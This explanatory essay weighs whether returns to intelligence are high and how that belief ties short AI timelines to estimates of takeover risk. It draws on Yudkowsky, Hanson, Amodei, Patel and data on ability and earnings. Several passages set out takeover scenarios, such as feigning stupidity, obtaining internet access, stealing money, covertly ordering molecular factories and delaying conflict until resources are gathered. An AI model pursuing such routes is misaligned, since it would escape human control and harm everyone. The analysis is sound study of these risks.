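# Beliefs about returns to intelligence, and why they link short AI timelines to high estimates of AI risk

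## What returns to intelligence are, and which forecasts depend on them

Returns to intelligence are how much more an agent achieves when its intelligence rises and everything else stays the same. The phrase comes from economics, where people speak of returns to labour or to capital. Forecasts of how soon AI will transform the world, and of whether AI systems will end up in control of it, depend on how high these returns are. People who think the returns are high tend to expect the transformation soon and to consider AI control quite possible. Those who think the returns are low expect even a brilliant machine to spend much of its time waiting for experimental results and official approval.

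The two camps can agree about an AI's capabilities and still disagree about the returns to its intelligence. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, described an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and runs as millions of copies, each working 10 to 100 times faster than a person. He thought such a system could help defeat most diseases and lift billions of people out of poverty within five to ten years. The economist Tyler Cowen replied on his blog, Marginal Revolution, in *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario*. He agreed with much of the essay and did not dispute its description of the AI, but he expected slower progress because he thought human imperfections and existing laws and institutions would limit it more than Amodei allows.

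Both men accept that the AI has these abilities, so testing for them couldn't settle the disagreement. They disagree about how much bottlenecks would limit the result. Bottlenecks are scarce inputs other than intelligence, such as experiments, materials or permission.

### Intelligence and power

Intelligence here means skill at mental work, such as reasoning, learning, planning and inventing, across many subjects. Amodei uses the word in about this sense, as does the economist Robin Hanson, who defined it on his blog Overcoming Bias in 2014 as the ability to do mental tasks, averaged over many of them. Power means the ability to change the world as one wants, by any means, including authority, money, tools and allies. The two are distinct, since a dull king has much more power than a brilliant prisoner, so we can ask how much power a given amount of intelligence provides.

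The best-known definition in AI research doesn't separate intelligence from the success it may bring. In *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) drew on features shared by many earlier definitions to write their own: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." This suits their purpose, which was to compare very different machines on one scale, but it makes the definition unsuitable for asking about returns to intelligence. If a more intelligent agent is by definition one that achieves more, then more intelligence always brings more success, and no evidence is needed to show it. A sceptic who thinks that intelligent agents often fail because they lack money or allies cannot express that view using this definition.

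Legg and Hutter, in *Universal Intelligence* (2007), reduce the problem a little by scoring an agent across a very wide range of environments, so it gets no credit for happening to be rich in one of them. But the score still measures success. They also recognize that some kinds of success are poor measures of intelligence, since bacteria might be the most intelligent life on Earth if survival or number of offspring were the measure.

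Units are also a problem. An IQ score only places a person relative to a group, as Legg and Hutter point out, which is little help with machines that may differ from one another by orders of magnitude. A claim about the effect of doubling an agent's intelligence is therefore unclear unless it specifies what doubles. In practice people use a proxy, such as computing power, thinking speed, or the distance between an ordinary scientist and Einstein, and a curve that looks steep when plotted against one proxy can look flat against another. Some of the disagreement over returns is probably about which proxy to use.

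In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky compares the problem of defining intelligence to the one early scientists faced when asking why fire is hot. Defining fire as the release of phlogiston, a substance chemists once believed burning things gave off, assumes an answer to that question. His preferred definition of intelligence is "efficient cross-domain optimization", which means hitting narrow targets in a large space of possibilities, in many fields, without wasting computation. When the targets are future states of the world, this amounts to consequentialist planning, or choosing the actions whose predicted results best serve a goal. He concedes that the definition may be poor for arguing about returns.

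Definitions can also bias the question toward low returns. Yudkowsky gives the example of a proposal to count something as self-improvement only if it raises the Kolmogorov complexity of an isolated system (the length of the shortest program that would reproduce it). Under that definition, self-improvement provably goes no faster than the logarithm of time, but the proof is irrelevant to an AI that rents more servers or writes itself a better successor. Hanson's definition also favors low returns, though less strongly. If intelligence is an average over many separate skills, there is no single place to improve it, and Hanson had already argued in a 2011 Overcoming Bias post, *The Betterness Explosion*, that improving many diverse abilities at once is very hard.

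### Three conversions

"Returns to intelligence" covers at least three kinds of gain from an AI's thinking. An AI can do AI research and produce better AI, a gain Yudkowsky calls returns on cognitive reinvestment. It can advance science and increase output, for example by developing medicines or making steel cheaper. It can also defeat opponents, in a chess match or a war.

High returns to intelligence in one area do not guarantee high returns in another. An optimising compiler, a program that rewrites other programs to run faster, is very useful, but when run on its own code it makes itself slightly faster once and then finds nothing more to improve. The writer Kaj Sotala recounts this example in Hanson and Yudkowsky's *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013), which collects the two men's arguments about "foom", their word for an AI that improves itself explosively. Conversely, an AI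 might improve its own software every week and still be unable to tell which theory of particle physics is true, because the accelerator data do not exist. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov, used computation to win at chess, but it made no scientific discoveries and could not have designed its successor.

Amodei, for example, holds such a mixed view. He thinks AI will probably help build better AI and will keep getting smarter quickly. But he expects this to matter less than one might imagine for the rest of science, because factors other than intelligence eventually determine how fast it advances.

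### Absolute and relative returns

Absolute returns are how much more an agent produces, and relative returns are how much more reliably it wins a contest. The same change can raise one and lower the other. In his debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky describes a new kind of wolf that burns 10 percent more energy a day and hunts 20 percent better. It displaces the old wolves entirely, but if the supply of prey stays fixed, the same land feeds about 9 percent fewer wolves. He also describes a firm that spends a few million to cut its production costs by 30 percent. Its competitors do the same, so the firm gains no advantage over them and customers get all the savings.

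Whether returns in chess diminish depends on how they are measured. Yudkowsky notes that multiplying a program's computing power seems to add a roughly constant number of points to its Elo rating, the standard measure of playing strength. Each tenfold increase in hardware adds about as many points as the last, so the return per processor diminishes steeply. Yet a given rating gap implies, in theory, the same odds at any level. A player who is 200 points ahead should take about three quarters of the score against an amateur or a master. A program with ten times its rival's hardware therefore keeps its edge however strong both become, as long as the game has headroom, the distance between the best human performance at a task and the best performance possible. Noughts and crosses has no headroom, because a careful child can draw every game, even against a superintelligence.

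Relative returns also depend on the conditions of competition. In 2008 Hanson listed conditions that let the best competitor pull far ahead of the rest, among them unequal resources, wins that make further wins easier, and designs whose quality depends on a few crucial choices. Leaked information, shared standards and mutual dependence shrink the gap. Yudkowsky accepted the whole list and added how quickly a competitor can use its output to improve itself, but he and Hanson disagreed about which factors would outweigh the others.

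Hanson's view had changed little by 2014. Writing on Overcoming Bias, he found it plausible that machines would eventually do nearly all mental tasks better than people, and he allowed that they might greatly speed up economic growth. But he could not see how one project with a tiny share of the world's resources could out-innovate everyone else put together. His view implies high absolute returns to intelligence but modest relative returns.

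### The two forecasts

Timelines are estimates of when AI will reach a given level of capability or effect on the world. The effect is usually that of transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. Takeover means AI systems gaining control of the world against human wishes, and humans being unable to reverse it. Many arguments for the danger of takeover rely on the idea of a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for its holder to dominate all rivals.

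If greater intelligence readily produces better AI and more output, an intelligent machine could transform the world soon after it is built, which implies shorter timelines. If greater intelligence also readily helps an AI defeat opponents, an AI with a modest lead could beat everyone who tries to stop it, and takeover looks more likely. A general belief in high returns to intelligence could therefore lead someone to both forecasts, even if neither forecast affects the other.

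These forecasts depend on different conversions, though, so a person can consistently expect AI to transform the economy fast without expecting any AI to win control of it. Takeover also depends on the AI's goals. Yudkowsky, who thinks the returns are high, says that a very powerful AI could be good or bad depending on its goals, and that high returns mainly raise the stakes of getting those goals right. Amodei bases both his hopes and his fears on the same level of capability. *The Adolescence of Technology*, his essay on AI's risks, starts by repeating the definition of powerful AI from his earlier essay on its benefits.

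### From Good's explosion to Amodei's margins

In 1965 I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on early computers, imagined a machine that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one such activity, Good reasoned, the machine could design a better one, and an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow. But this argument doesn't establish how much better the new machine would be, or whether the next improvement would take ten times as much work as the last. An explosion also requires something like what the philosopher David Chalmers later named the proportionality thesis, which holds that a given increase in intelligence yields an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems that one can design.

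Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about that gap in a long exchange of blog posts in late 2008. Hanson asked readers to imagine UberTool, a company that uses its tools to improve its tools, keeps the improvements to itself, and plans to suddenly enter and dominate most industries. The nearest real case he knew was Douglas Engelbart, whose team showed the public the computer mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in a single demonstration in 1968. Engelbart understood better than almost anyone that computers could help people build better computer tools, but he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and his team dispersed. Hanson concluded that most tools need thousands of small insights, which usually accumulate across a large community.

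Yudkowsky thought Engelbart's loop left out the most important step, which was improving the inventor's own mind. Better tools did not change the brains of the people who used them, whereas an AI could rewrite the machinery that does its inventing. Sotala illustrates the difference with a bond. If an investor spends the interest every year, total earnings grow linearly, as y = mt, but if the investor reinvests it, growth follows dy/dt = my, which gives the exponential y = e^(mt).

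Each man had a fair complaint about the other's method. Hanson relied on models of economic growth that researchers had tested for decades, and he objected that nobody had checked Yudkowsky's theory against history. Yudkowsky answered that economists had built and tested those models only on economies where unmodified human brains did the thinking.

In his 2013 report, *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky sketched curves that the returns might follow. He noted that others had proposed formulas for sharp speedups in economic or technological growth but had made very little attempt to treat Good's intelligence explosion formally. He borrowed a number from nuclear physics, k, which is the average number of new neutrons that each neutron in a pile of uranium produces. The reaction dies away if k is below 1 and grows if k is above 1. In the first man-made chain reaction, in Chicago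 in 1942, k was 1.0006 and the neutron count doubled every two minutes. The doubling took that long only because a small share of the neutrons were released late. If the neutrons released immediately had been enough to produce the same k, the count would have doubled every tenth of a second.

For minds, k below 1 means what Yudkowsky calls an intelligence fizzle. Suppose an AI puts work w into improving itself and gets back only log(w). Reinvesting the gain yields log(w + log(w)), then log(w + log(w + log(w))), and the sequence levels off almost at once. With w = 1,000 and natural logarithms, the first three values are 6.9078, 6.9146 and 6.9146. If k is slightly above 1, AI becomes part of a world economy that already reinvests its gains, and growth speeds up gradually. Yudkowsky attributes roughly this view to Hanson. If k is far above 1, the first AI to sustain its own improvement gets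 far ahead of everyone else.

Yudkowsky's scenario for a large k covers all three conversions in a few sentences. The AI rewrites its software and buys or steals more hardware. It works out how to predict protein structures, emails DNA sequences to laboratories that make proteins to order, and obtains its own molecular factories. Only the self-rewriting depends on k. The laboratory steps depend on returns in science, which could be poor even if k were enormous, and Yudkowsky himself calls the move from argument to scenario disputable. AlphaFold, a specialised system whose creators shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, has since largely solved protein structure prediction, and no molecular factories have followed. This is weak evidence, since AlphaFold is nothing like the general agent in the scenario, but solving one step evidently does not guarantee the next.

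Yudkowsky wanted each side to write down its curve precisely enough that past observations, such as the evolution of human brains or the progress of chess programs, could refute it. He presented this as an open problem and did not claim to have measured k.

Amodei introduced the phrase "marginal returns to intelligence" in 2024, shifting the discussion from a single curve of returns to a separate one for each task. In his example, hiring more pilots does little for an air force that has no planes left for them to fly. Planes and pilots are complements, meaning that more of one helps little when the other is fixed. He proposed asking, for each task, what intelligence needs alongside it, how much being smarter helps, and on what timescale. He rejected the idea that superior intelligence would transform the world in seconds or days, but found it equally implausible that it would add very little.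 The timescale matters because a clever agent can set about making some of the missing inputs. An air force short of planes can put its cleverest people to work on building them.

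## The argument that a small cognitive advantage brings decisive power

Yudkowsky thinks a lead in intelligence tends to become a lead in everything else, because a good enough planner can find ways past most shortages. For example, an air force that puts clever people to work on building planes will eventually have enough of them. The argument has four premises. A better planner finds options that its opponents miss. The real world is full of such options. The planner can reinvest what it gains, so its lead grows. And if it starts without money, tools or helpers, it can use its intelligence to get them.

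The conclusion needs all four premises. For example, a brilliant planner playing noughts and crosses can find no better strategy than a competent player already uses. A brilliant prisoner whom nobody will talk to may find many plans but be unable to carry out any of them.

### Yudkowsky's case

In *The Power of Intelligence*, an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which he co-founded, Yudkowsky imagines someone watching the animals of five million years ago. Some had claws, and others had shells or venom, but none had won their long arms race. Human ancestors had soft fingers, too weak to break a tree. It would have seemed absurd that their descendants would one day work steel, since their bodies could not produce nearly enough heat to melt metal, or alter DNA, which is far too small for fingers to grip. Humans did both through long chains of intermediate steps that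 nobody could have listed by looking at their ancestors' bodies. Yudkowsky thinks of intelligence as the ability to search for such chains.

He has a similar answer for people who ask where an AI would get money. The first humans had no money. People invented it, and it works because they believe in it. The comparison is imperfect, because an AI would arrive in a world where people already own and guard the money. But the AI would also find a working economy, with jobs, customers and banks, which the first humans did not have.

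Yudkowsky's short story *That Alien Message* (2008) puts humans in the position of the AI. In a world where the average IQ is 140 and one person in a thousand could be an Einstein, stars begin to change brightness, one per second, and each change carries one bit. After 4,194,304 bits, or about a month and a half, the changes stop. Scientists work out that the bits form a picture of objects in five-dimensional space. More pictures follow, one every ten years, and from them people infer the physics of another universe. Its inhabitants are fairly unintelligent aliens who are apparently running the human universe as a simulation.

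The humans then escape, over what is three days for the aliens. They pretend to be stupid, persuade the aliens to give them Internet access, and break into the aliens' computers. They then build molecular factories by much the same laboratory route as the AI in Yudkowsky's self-improvement scenario, using stolen money to pay an unsuspecting alien to mix some vials that arrive in the post.

The story makes it easy to see how thinking could bring in money and helpers, but it gives the humans an enormous advantage. They live through half a billion years in those three days, so they are about 60 billion times faster than the aliens. Amodei's imagined AI is only 10 to 100 times faster than a person. The humans also escape on their first attempt, which a fiction writer can easily arrange.

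Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, made the case at book length in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025), they conclude that people who build superhuman AI will by default lose control of it. The book's online *Resources for Chapter 6* explains that the chapter "We'd Lose" addresses questions such as how an AI stuck inside a computer could threaten anyone, and whether even a superintelligence would need a long time to develop a decisive technology.

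### Predicting the winner without predicting the moves

Yudkowsky and Soares think that one can expect an AI to win without knowing which plan it would use, a question sceptics often ask. *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, on the book's website, gives the example of the chess program Stockfish 17. To predict its moves you would have to play at least as well as it does, but you can easily predict that it will beat you. They expect that the smarter an AI planning in the real world is, the harder its actions will be to predict, while its success in achieving its goals will be easier to predict.

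The argument depends on a consequentialist planner's ability to work around obstacles. When someone blocks its plan, the planner predicts that the plan will fail, gives it a low score and chooses the next best, whereas a machine following a fixed recipe would stop. To stop the planner, an opponent has to block every good plan the planner can find, including plans the opponent has never thought of.

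How much a planner gains from examining more routes to a goal depends on how many of them would work. Suppose that each route has a 1 percent chance of working, independently of the others, and that the planner can tell which ones work by thinking about them. A planner that can examine 30 routes finds a workable one with probability 1 − 0.99^30, or 26 percent. If it can examine 300, the probability is 95 percent. But if only one route in 10,000 works, examining 300 succeeds just 3 percent of the time, and a tenfold advantage in search is worth little. The argument therefore depends heavily on the premise that the world is full of missed options.

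The chess comparison also has a gap, because we can predict Stockfish's victory from the many games it has already played, and no AI has a comparable record of getting its way against organised human opposition. Yudkowsky and Soares also treat intelligence as prediction and steering, an account they expand in *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*. This raises the same problem as Legg and Hutter's definition. Reason's review, *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, accused them of defining intelligence so that their conclusion follows automatically. They could avoid the complaint by making a claim that evidence could refute, namely that an AI that is better than people at reasoning and inventing will also be better at getting its way.

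A planner doesn't have to be better at everything to win. *Generalisation isn't actually that important* describes a chess position in which White has extra pieces but can't use them to make progress, so Black can draw by moving the king back and forth. A person sees this easily, but Stockfish evaluates the position as winning for White until its search nears the point where the 50-move rule makes the game a draw. Stockfish still dominates human players because they can rarely steer a game into a position like that. Likewise, an AI's odd weaknesses would help its opponents only if they could force it into situations where those weaknesses matter.

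### How small edges add up

Elo ratings give a convenient way to turn a difference in skill into a chance of winning. If one player's rating exceeds the other's by d points, the stronger player's expected score per game is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)),

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. A 100-point lead gives 1 / (1 + 0.562), or 64 percent. With a 400-point lead the expected score is 1 / 1.1, or 91 percent.

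A stronger player is more likely to win a match than a single game. In *Complexity no Bar to AI*, Gwern compares Magnus Carlsen, whose rating peaked at about 2882, with Komodo, probably the strongest chess program of 2016, at 3358. The 476-point gap gives Komodo an expected score of 94 percent per game. If we ignore draws and treat this as its chance of winning each game, Komodo wins a five-game match about 99.8 percent of the time.

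Much smaller edges become decisive in a longer contest. Suppose one side has a 60 percent chance of winning each of 101 independent rounds and needs to win most of them. It wins 60.6 rounds on average, with a standard deviation of √(101 × 0.6 × 0.4), or about 4.9. It loses only if it wins 50 rounds or fewer, which is about two standard deviations below the average, so it has about a 98 percent chance of winning the contest.

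| Chance of winning each round | Chance of winning most of 11 rounds | Chance of winning most of 101 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 51% | 53% | 58% |
| 55% | 63% | 84% |
| 60% | 75% | 98% |

These figures hold only if the rounds are independent. If a single fact, such as who controls the electricity supply, decides all 101 rounds at once, then a 60 percent chance of winning each round is only a 60 percent chance of winning the contest. Partial dependence can lower the chance further. For example, an AI might win 80 percent of rounds if nobody has noticed what it is doing and 40 percent if somebody has. If both situations are equally likely, it still wins 60 percent of rounds on average. But its overall chance of winning the contest is 51 percent, because it wins almost every time if it stays unnoticed and about 2 percent of the time if it doesn't.

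How much a small advantage helps also depends on whether one must win every round or only most of them. A conspirator who must avoid discovery at every step has to win every round. With a 60 percent chance at each of ten steps, the chance of getting through them all is 0.6 percent, and even at 95 percent per step it is only about 60 percent.

The Elo formula also assumes that both players start with the same pieces. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* estimates how well AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess program, would play without its queen. Its normal rating is about 3500, and each pawn's worth of material is worth roughly 200 points, so losing the queen should cut its effective rating to around 1500. By the formula, a grandmaster rated 2500 would then score 99.7 percent against it. This figure is extrapolated from rough estimates, so the exact number deserves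 little weight. But a new AI would also start at a material disadvantage, because people already hold the land, the factories and the armies. It would need either a very large edge in planning or a way to delay open conflict until it had gathered resources. The humans in *That Alien Message* delay conflict by hiding how intelligent they are.

### Chimpanzees and culture

People who argue that the world offers many options a smarter mind could use usually cite the difference between humans and chimpanzees. *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* sets out the comparison before questioning it. Humans are a bit like chimpanzees but substantially smarter, and humans control the future of life on Earth, including that of chimpanzees.

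The timing fits this explanation badly. Vinding (2020), in *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, points out that the great leap in human abilities came long after our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. The split happened at least five million years ago, and people with brains about as large as ours have existed for roughly 300,000 years, but farming began only about 12,000 years ago. Human power then grew enormously while human brains changed little, so something other than innate intelligence must have grown.

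Culture is the obvious alternative explanation for human power. People copy one another's techniques, keep what works and add small improvements, until a group has methods that none of its members could have invented. Henrich and Tennie, in *Cultural Evolution in Chimpanzees and Humans*, apply the theory of this process to both species. If culture explains most of human power, then a large population that accumulates knowledge over generations is a better model of where that power came from than a single clever mind.

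Yet chimpanzees that grow up among people don't learn to smelt iron. A mind has to be good enough to absorb what others know and add to it, and a modest improvement in that ability may have allowed knowledge to accumulate. On this account, brains and culture each make the other more useful. The comparison between humans and chimpanzees is then much better evidence for a threshold, below which almost no knowledge accumulates, than for steady gains from each further increase in intelligence. We have no idea whether there is a second threshold above human intelligence.

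The cultural explanation supports both sides of the argument about AI. An AI that learns from human writing starts with much of what culture took millennia to produce, and its copies can share new discoveries at once. But people can use the same writing, so the AI's position relative to us is unlike ours relative to chimpanzees. Vinding adds that chimpanzees can hardly understand human politics or science, whereas people can already say a good deal, in physical and computational terms, about any possible future intelligence. For example, they know that its resources will be finite.

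### Data and experiments

Yudkowsky's *That Alien Message* is often quoted for its claim that an ideally reasoning superintelligence with a webcam would think of general relativity by the third frame of a falling apple, though perhaps not as its leading theory. Yudkowsky accepts that data limit what any reasoner can infer. On average, one more bit can eliminate at most half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by their probability, and a bit uncorrelated with a quantity provides no information about it. But he thinks that human scientists, including Einstein, come nowhere near these limits.

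*Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* discusses this example. Three frames take about a tenth of a second, during which an apple falls some 5 centimetres. Near the Earth's surface, general relativity changes Newton's prediction by roughly one part in a billion. Over 5 centimetres, that difference is less than the width of an atom, too small for any webcam to detect. A superintelligence could think of general relativity, but the video would give it no reason to prefer that theory to Newton's or to any other theory under which apples fall.

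Yudkowsky's claim is consistent with this, since he says only that the machine would have the idea. But a planner trying to build something has to know which of its ideas are true. The humans in his story also need the aliens' data. They read a handful of the aliens' physics papers and learn more from those experiments than the aliens did.

Experiments also take time. In *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, Yudkowsky and Soares admit that minds a thousand times faster than ours would not necessarily produce technology a thousand times faster. They compare research to a three-hour shopping trip that includes two hours of riding a horse to the shop and back. A car ten times faster than the horse cuts the travel time to 12 minutes, but the whole trip still takes an hour and 12 minutes, so it is only 2.5 times faster. Even an infinitely fast car would make the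 trip no more than three times faster.

Proponents reply that intelligence can also shorten the time spent on experiments, because a smarter experimenter learns more from each one, designs more informative ones and runs more of them in parallel. This is surely true when experiments are badly designed, but intelligence helps less when a drug trial has to wait for patients to age. In a contest, a delay that both sides face doesn't remove the smarter side's advantage, though it gives the other side time to notice and respond.

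Some things may remain unpredictable however much data a planner has. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* sets out the argument that the computation needed for exact simulation grows exponentially, while simplified models accumulate errors, so that beyond some point extra intelligence adds little foresight. Planners can often manage without foresight, as someone who can't forecast next month's weather can still put a roof on the house. Gwern cites a remark attributed to the mathematician John von Neumann that we shall predict the stable processes and control the unstable ones.

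### Computational hardness

Another objection is that, as plans get longer, finding the best one becomes too hard even for a very fast machine. A plan made of n yes-or-no choices has 2^n versions. If the only way to find the best one is to try them all, a computer a thousand times faster can handle only about ten more choices in the same time, because 2^10 is 1,024. Such a machine would then plan only slightly further ahead than its rivals.

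The technologist Ramez Naam used an argument of this kind against the intelligence explosion. If the difficulty of designing a mind rises with the square of its intelligence, an AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design a mind √2, or about 1.4, times as intelligent as the team. The new mind would be only about 70 percent as intelligent as the AI that designed it. Gwern replies that the AI could do better by copying itself. Naam also assumes a fixed amount of computing power, but a successful AI might obtain much more.

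Gwern's main reply is that hardness results usually concern exact solutions with worst-case guarantees, which planners rarely need. The travelling salesman problem, finding the shortest tour of a set of cities, is a textbook example of a hard problem. Yet people have solved a case with 85,900 cities exactly, and by 2007 they had found a tour of 1,904,711 cities within 0.05 percent of the shortest possible. A planner can also change the problem. For example, warehouse owners put lines and barcodes on the floor so that robots can always locate themselves, which is much easier than giving them human eyesight.

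Gwern adds that slight improvements can matter a great deal in competition, even if a better planner could solve only slightly larger problems. A shipping company that cuts the last one or two percent of waste from its routes gains a major advantage if profit margins are only a few percent. Gwern quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson making a similar point, that robots would need only better rules of thumb than ours to take over the world, not quick solutions to every hard problem.

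A commenter in LessWrong's discussion of Gwern's essay *Complexity no bar to AI* objected that computational complexity is still a decent guide to difficulty. Sorting a list is easy in theory and in practice, and simulating quantum mechanics is hard in both. That seems right, and it is compatible with Gwern's conclusion. He argues that complexity theory shows only that neither people nor machines are omnipotent, and that anyone who wants to limit an AI's power on these grounds has to analyse particular tasks in detail. This removes a general argument for low returns to intelligence but does not establish that returns are high.

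In October 2026 AI systems overturned one of the best-known hardness conjectures in computer science, the exponential time hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced in 1999. It concerns a logic puzzle called 3-SAT, in which the task is to determine whether any setting of n true-or-false variables meets every condition on a list. Each condition names three variables or their negations, at least one of which must be true. Trying all the settings takes about 2^n steps. According to the hypothesis, there is some constant c greater than zero such that every algorithm needs at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case, so a better algorithm could reduce the exponent, but the number of steps would still grow exponentially with n.

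Lance Fortnow describes OpenAI's refutation in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity. Leaving aside a factor that grows much more slowly, the new algorithm takes 2^O(n log log n / √(log n)) steps. As n grows, log log n / √(log n) shrinks towards zero, so the exponent eventually drops below cn for any positive c, however small. OpenAI also provided a computer-checked proof. Anthropic had also found its own refutation. *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), from Anthropic, reports that an internal Claude model produced the core algorithm on October 16 with no human input, while generating 14 million tokens, or fragments of text.

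None of this makes practical planning easier. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated how large a puzzle must be before the algorithm does better than trying every setting. The version that achieves the stated speed still tries every setting on any puzzle with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, and the observable universe has about 2^266 atoms.

Fortnow notes that the algorithm gives nothing new for the travelling salesman problem, because translating that problem into 3-SAT adds too many variables. The algorithm also doesn't settle P versus NP, the question of whether every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. The many hardness results that researchers derived from the hypothesis may still be true, but the hypothesis no longer supports them.

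The refutation shows that experts' confidence in a limit can rest on very little evidence. Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) reproduces notes from two years earlier about similar conjectures. One was that no algorithm can take a list of n numbers and find three that add up to zero in substantially fewer than n² steps. The notes give two reasons for believing it: many people had tried and failed to find a faster method, and the writer thought it was true. Past failures by people are weak evidence about what a better searcher would find. Gwern had already listed mistaken conjectures among the ways around computational hardness but ranked them lowest in practical importance, and Szeider's calculation fits that ranking.

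### Reinvestment and Hanson's objection

A small lead in AI capability becomes decisive only if returns on cognitive reinvestment rise as capability does. Let y be the capability of an AI project, and suppose one project starts at 1.1 and its rival at 1. If each improves in proportion to its capability, so that dy/dt = y, both grow exponentially and the leader stays exactly 10 percent ahead. If improvement rises only with the square root of capability, so that dy/dt = √y, the leader's percentage lead shrinks. By t = 10 the leader has reached 36.6 and the rival 36, a lead of less than 2 percent. If improvement rises with the square of capability, so that dy/dt = y², the solution is y = y₀/(1 − y₀t), where y₀ is the starting value. The leader's capability then becomes infinite at t = 1/1.1, which no real project's could, while the rival's has reached only 11.

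There is some evidence that a small lead in AI might grow. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* estimates that AI software is improving faster than the research effort behind it is growing. In its model, AI systems that automate AI research would therefore make progress accelerate even with a fixed amount of computing power. The paper expects two things to slow this acceleration: limited computing power restricts how many experiments can run at once, and training each new generation could take months. The acceleration would widen a lead if each project had to rely on its own discoveries.

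Hanson doubts that projects are so isolated, because he thinks the small insights behind progress accumulate across a large community. A project that does 1 percent of the world's research would have to be 99 times as productive per unit of effort as everyone else to match their combined output, which a slight advantage in intelligence would not achieve.

Recent results in mathematics are a hard test of this view. On one night in October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts that solved 372 major open problems. In Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026), Fortnow judged that theoretical computer science had progressed more in 24 hours than in the previous three decades combined. One organisation had out-innovated a whole field, which is what Hanson found hard to imagine, although OpenAI is not a small project. The results also support the premise that people miss many options, at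 least in mathematics. Those options were still hard to find, since the system solved fewer than 10 percent of the problems OpenAI gave it.

OpenAI's lead over its closest rival, however, looks small. Anthropic's model found its 3-SAT algorithm ten days before OpenAI announced the refutation, and Anthropic published its paper a day after the announcement. By October 28 Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had posted simpler proofs. Knowledge spread quickly, as Hanson would expect, and the leader was only slightly ahead even though the absolute returns to intelligence were very high. Mathematics may be unusual here, because anyone can check and reuse a published proof. A project that kept its discoveries secret could stay ahead for longer. Whether that would be long enough to gain decisive power depends on how quickly it could turn those discoveries into money, weapons or allies.

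## Whether intelligence is what gives people power

People who make great discoveries seldom end up with much money, many weapons or many allies. In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, Dwarkesh Patel (2026), who hosts a podcast on science, history and AI, observes that physicists do not run the world. He thinks power comes mostly from having the authority and trust to get many people to work with you. On his account, Donald Trump is powerful because hundreds of millions of people consider the American government legitimate and that government gives its president a great deal of authority, while Trump's skill at planning alone would explain little of his power.

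Patel thinks games are a misleading guide to whether intelligence gives people power. Go and Diplomacy, a board game of alliances and betrayals, isolate strategic reasoning and reward it. Neither player in Go starts with the power to make the other obey, as someone who commands an army might in real life.

Patel objects that by Legg and Hutter's definition, Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived. He therefore uses a narrower sense of intelligence, skill with abstract ideas, and suggests that extreme power may correlate even less with that skill than with height.

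He accepts that an AI could seek power, and that a digital mind could have whatever skills and drives Trump has, but he doubts that training AI on tasks such as coding does much to produce those skills. He expects automated firms to outcompete everyone else in normal capitalist ways, and doesn't expect a single AI to outthink the world.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor take a related view in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They consider intelligence too ill-defined to compare across species on a single scale, and prefer to discuss power. Humans gained most of their power through technology, while their brains changed little. If AI is another such technology, it adds to the power of the people who use it, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect people and organisations to stay in control. But an AI that can write software, hire contractors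 and run a factory would also gain power by using technology, so we can't infer from the history of tools who will hold the power that new tools bring.

### Earners, executives and politicians

We can check Patel's claim about people. For decades Sweden, Finland and Norway gave most young men an intelligence test when they were called up for military service, and researchers have matched the scores to the men's later careers. The men took the tests before their careers began, so success can't have raised their scores.

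Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol (2023), in *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners*, compared the cognitive test scores and wages of 59,000 Swedish men. Wages rose strongly with ability overall. But above €60,000 a year, average ability levelled off at one standard deviation above the mean, a score higher than that of about 84 percent of men. The top 1 percent of earners scored slightly worse than the men just below them in income. One of the researchers told the University of Amsterdam (2023) that luck and the social environment a person is born into probably play a major role at the top.

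The plateau may be specific to Sweden. Terviö (2023), in *On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation*, repeated the analysis in Finland and got nearly the same curve up to the top tenth of earners. Within that tenth, however, average ability in Finland climbs faster and faster towards the top. Among the top 1 percent of Finnish earners, 29 percent had scored in the highest of the test's nine bands. Terviö could not explain the difference. He speculated that rich Swedes might report more of their income as returns on capital, or that the Swedes who later became rich might have put less effort into the test.

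He and two colleagues, Bernt Bratsberg and Ole Rogeberg, then compared more than 350,000 men in Finland with as many in Norway. The curve is steepest at the top in both countries, according to their abstract, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *IQ matters more at the very top* (2024). Men in the top 1 percent of earners scored one standard deviation higher on average than men with median earnings, and almost none of them had very low scores.

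So two of the three countries show no plateau. In both, top earners are on average clever, but not exceptionally so. In Finland, the average man in the top 1 percent of earners scored higher on the test than about 80 percent of men.

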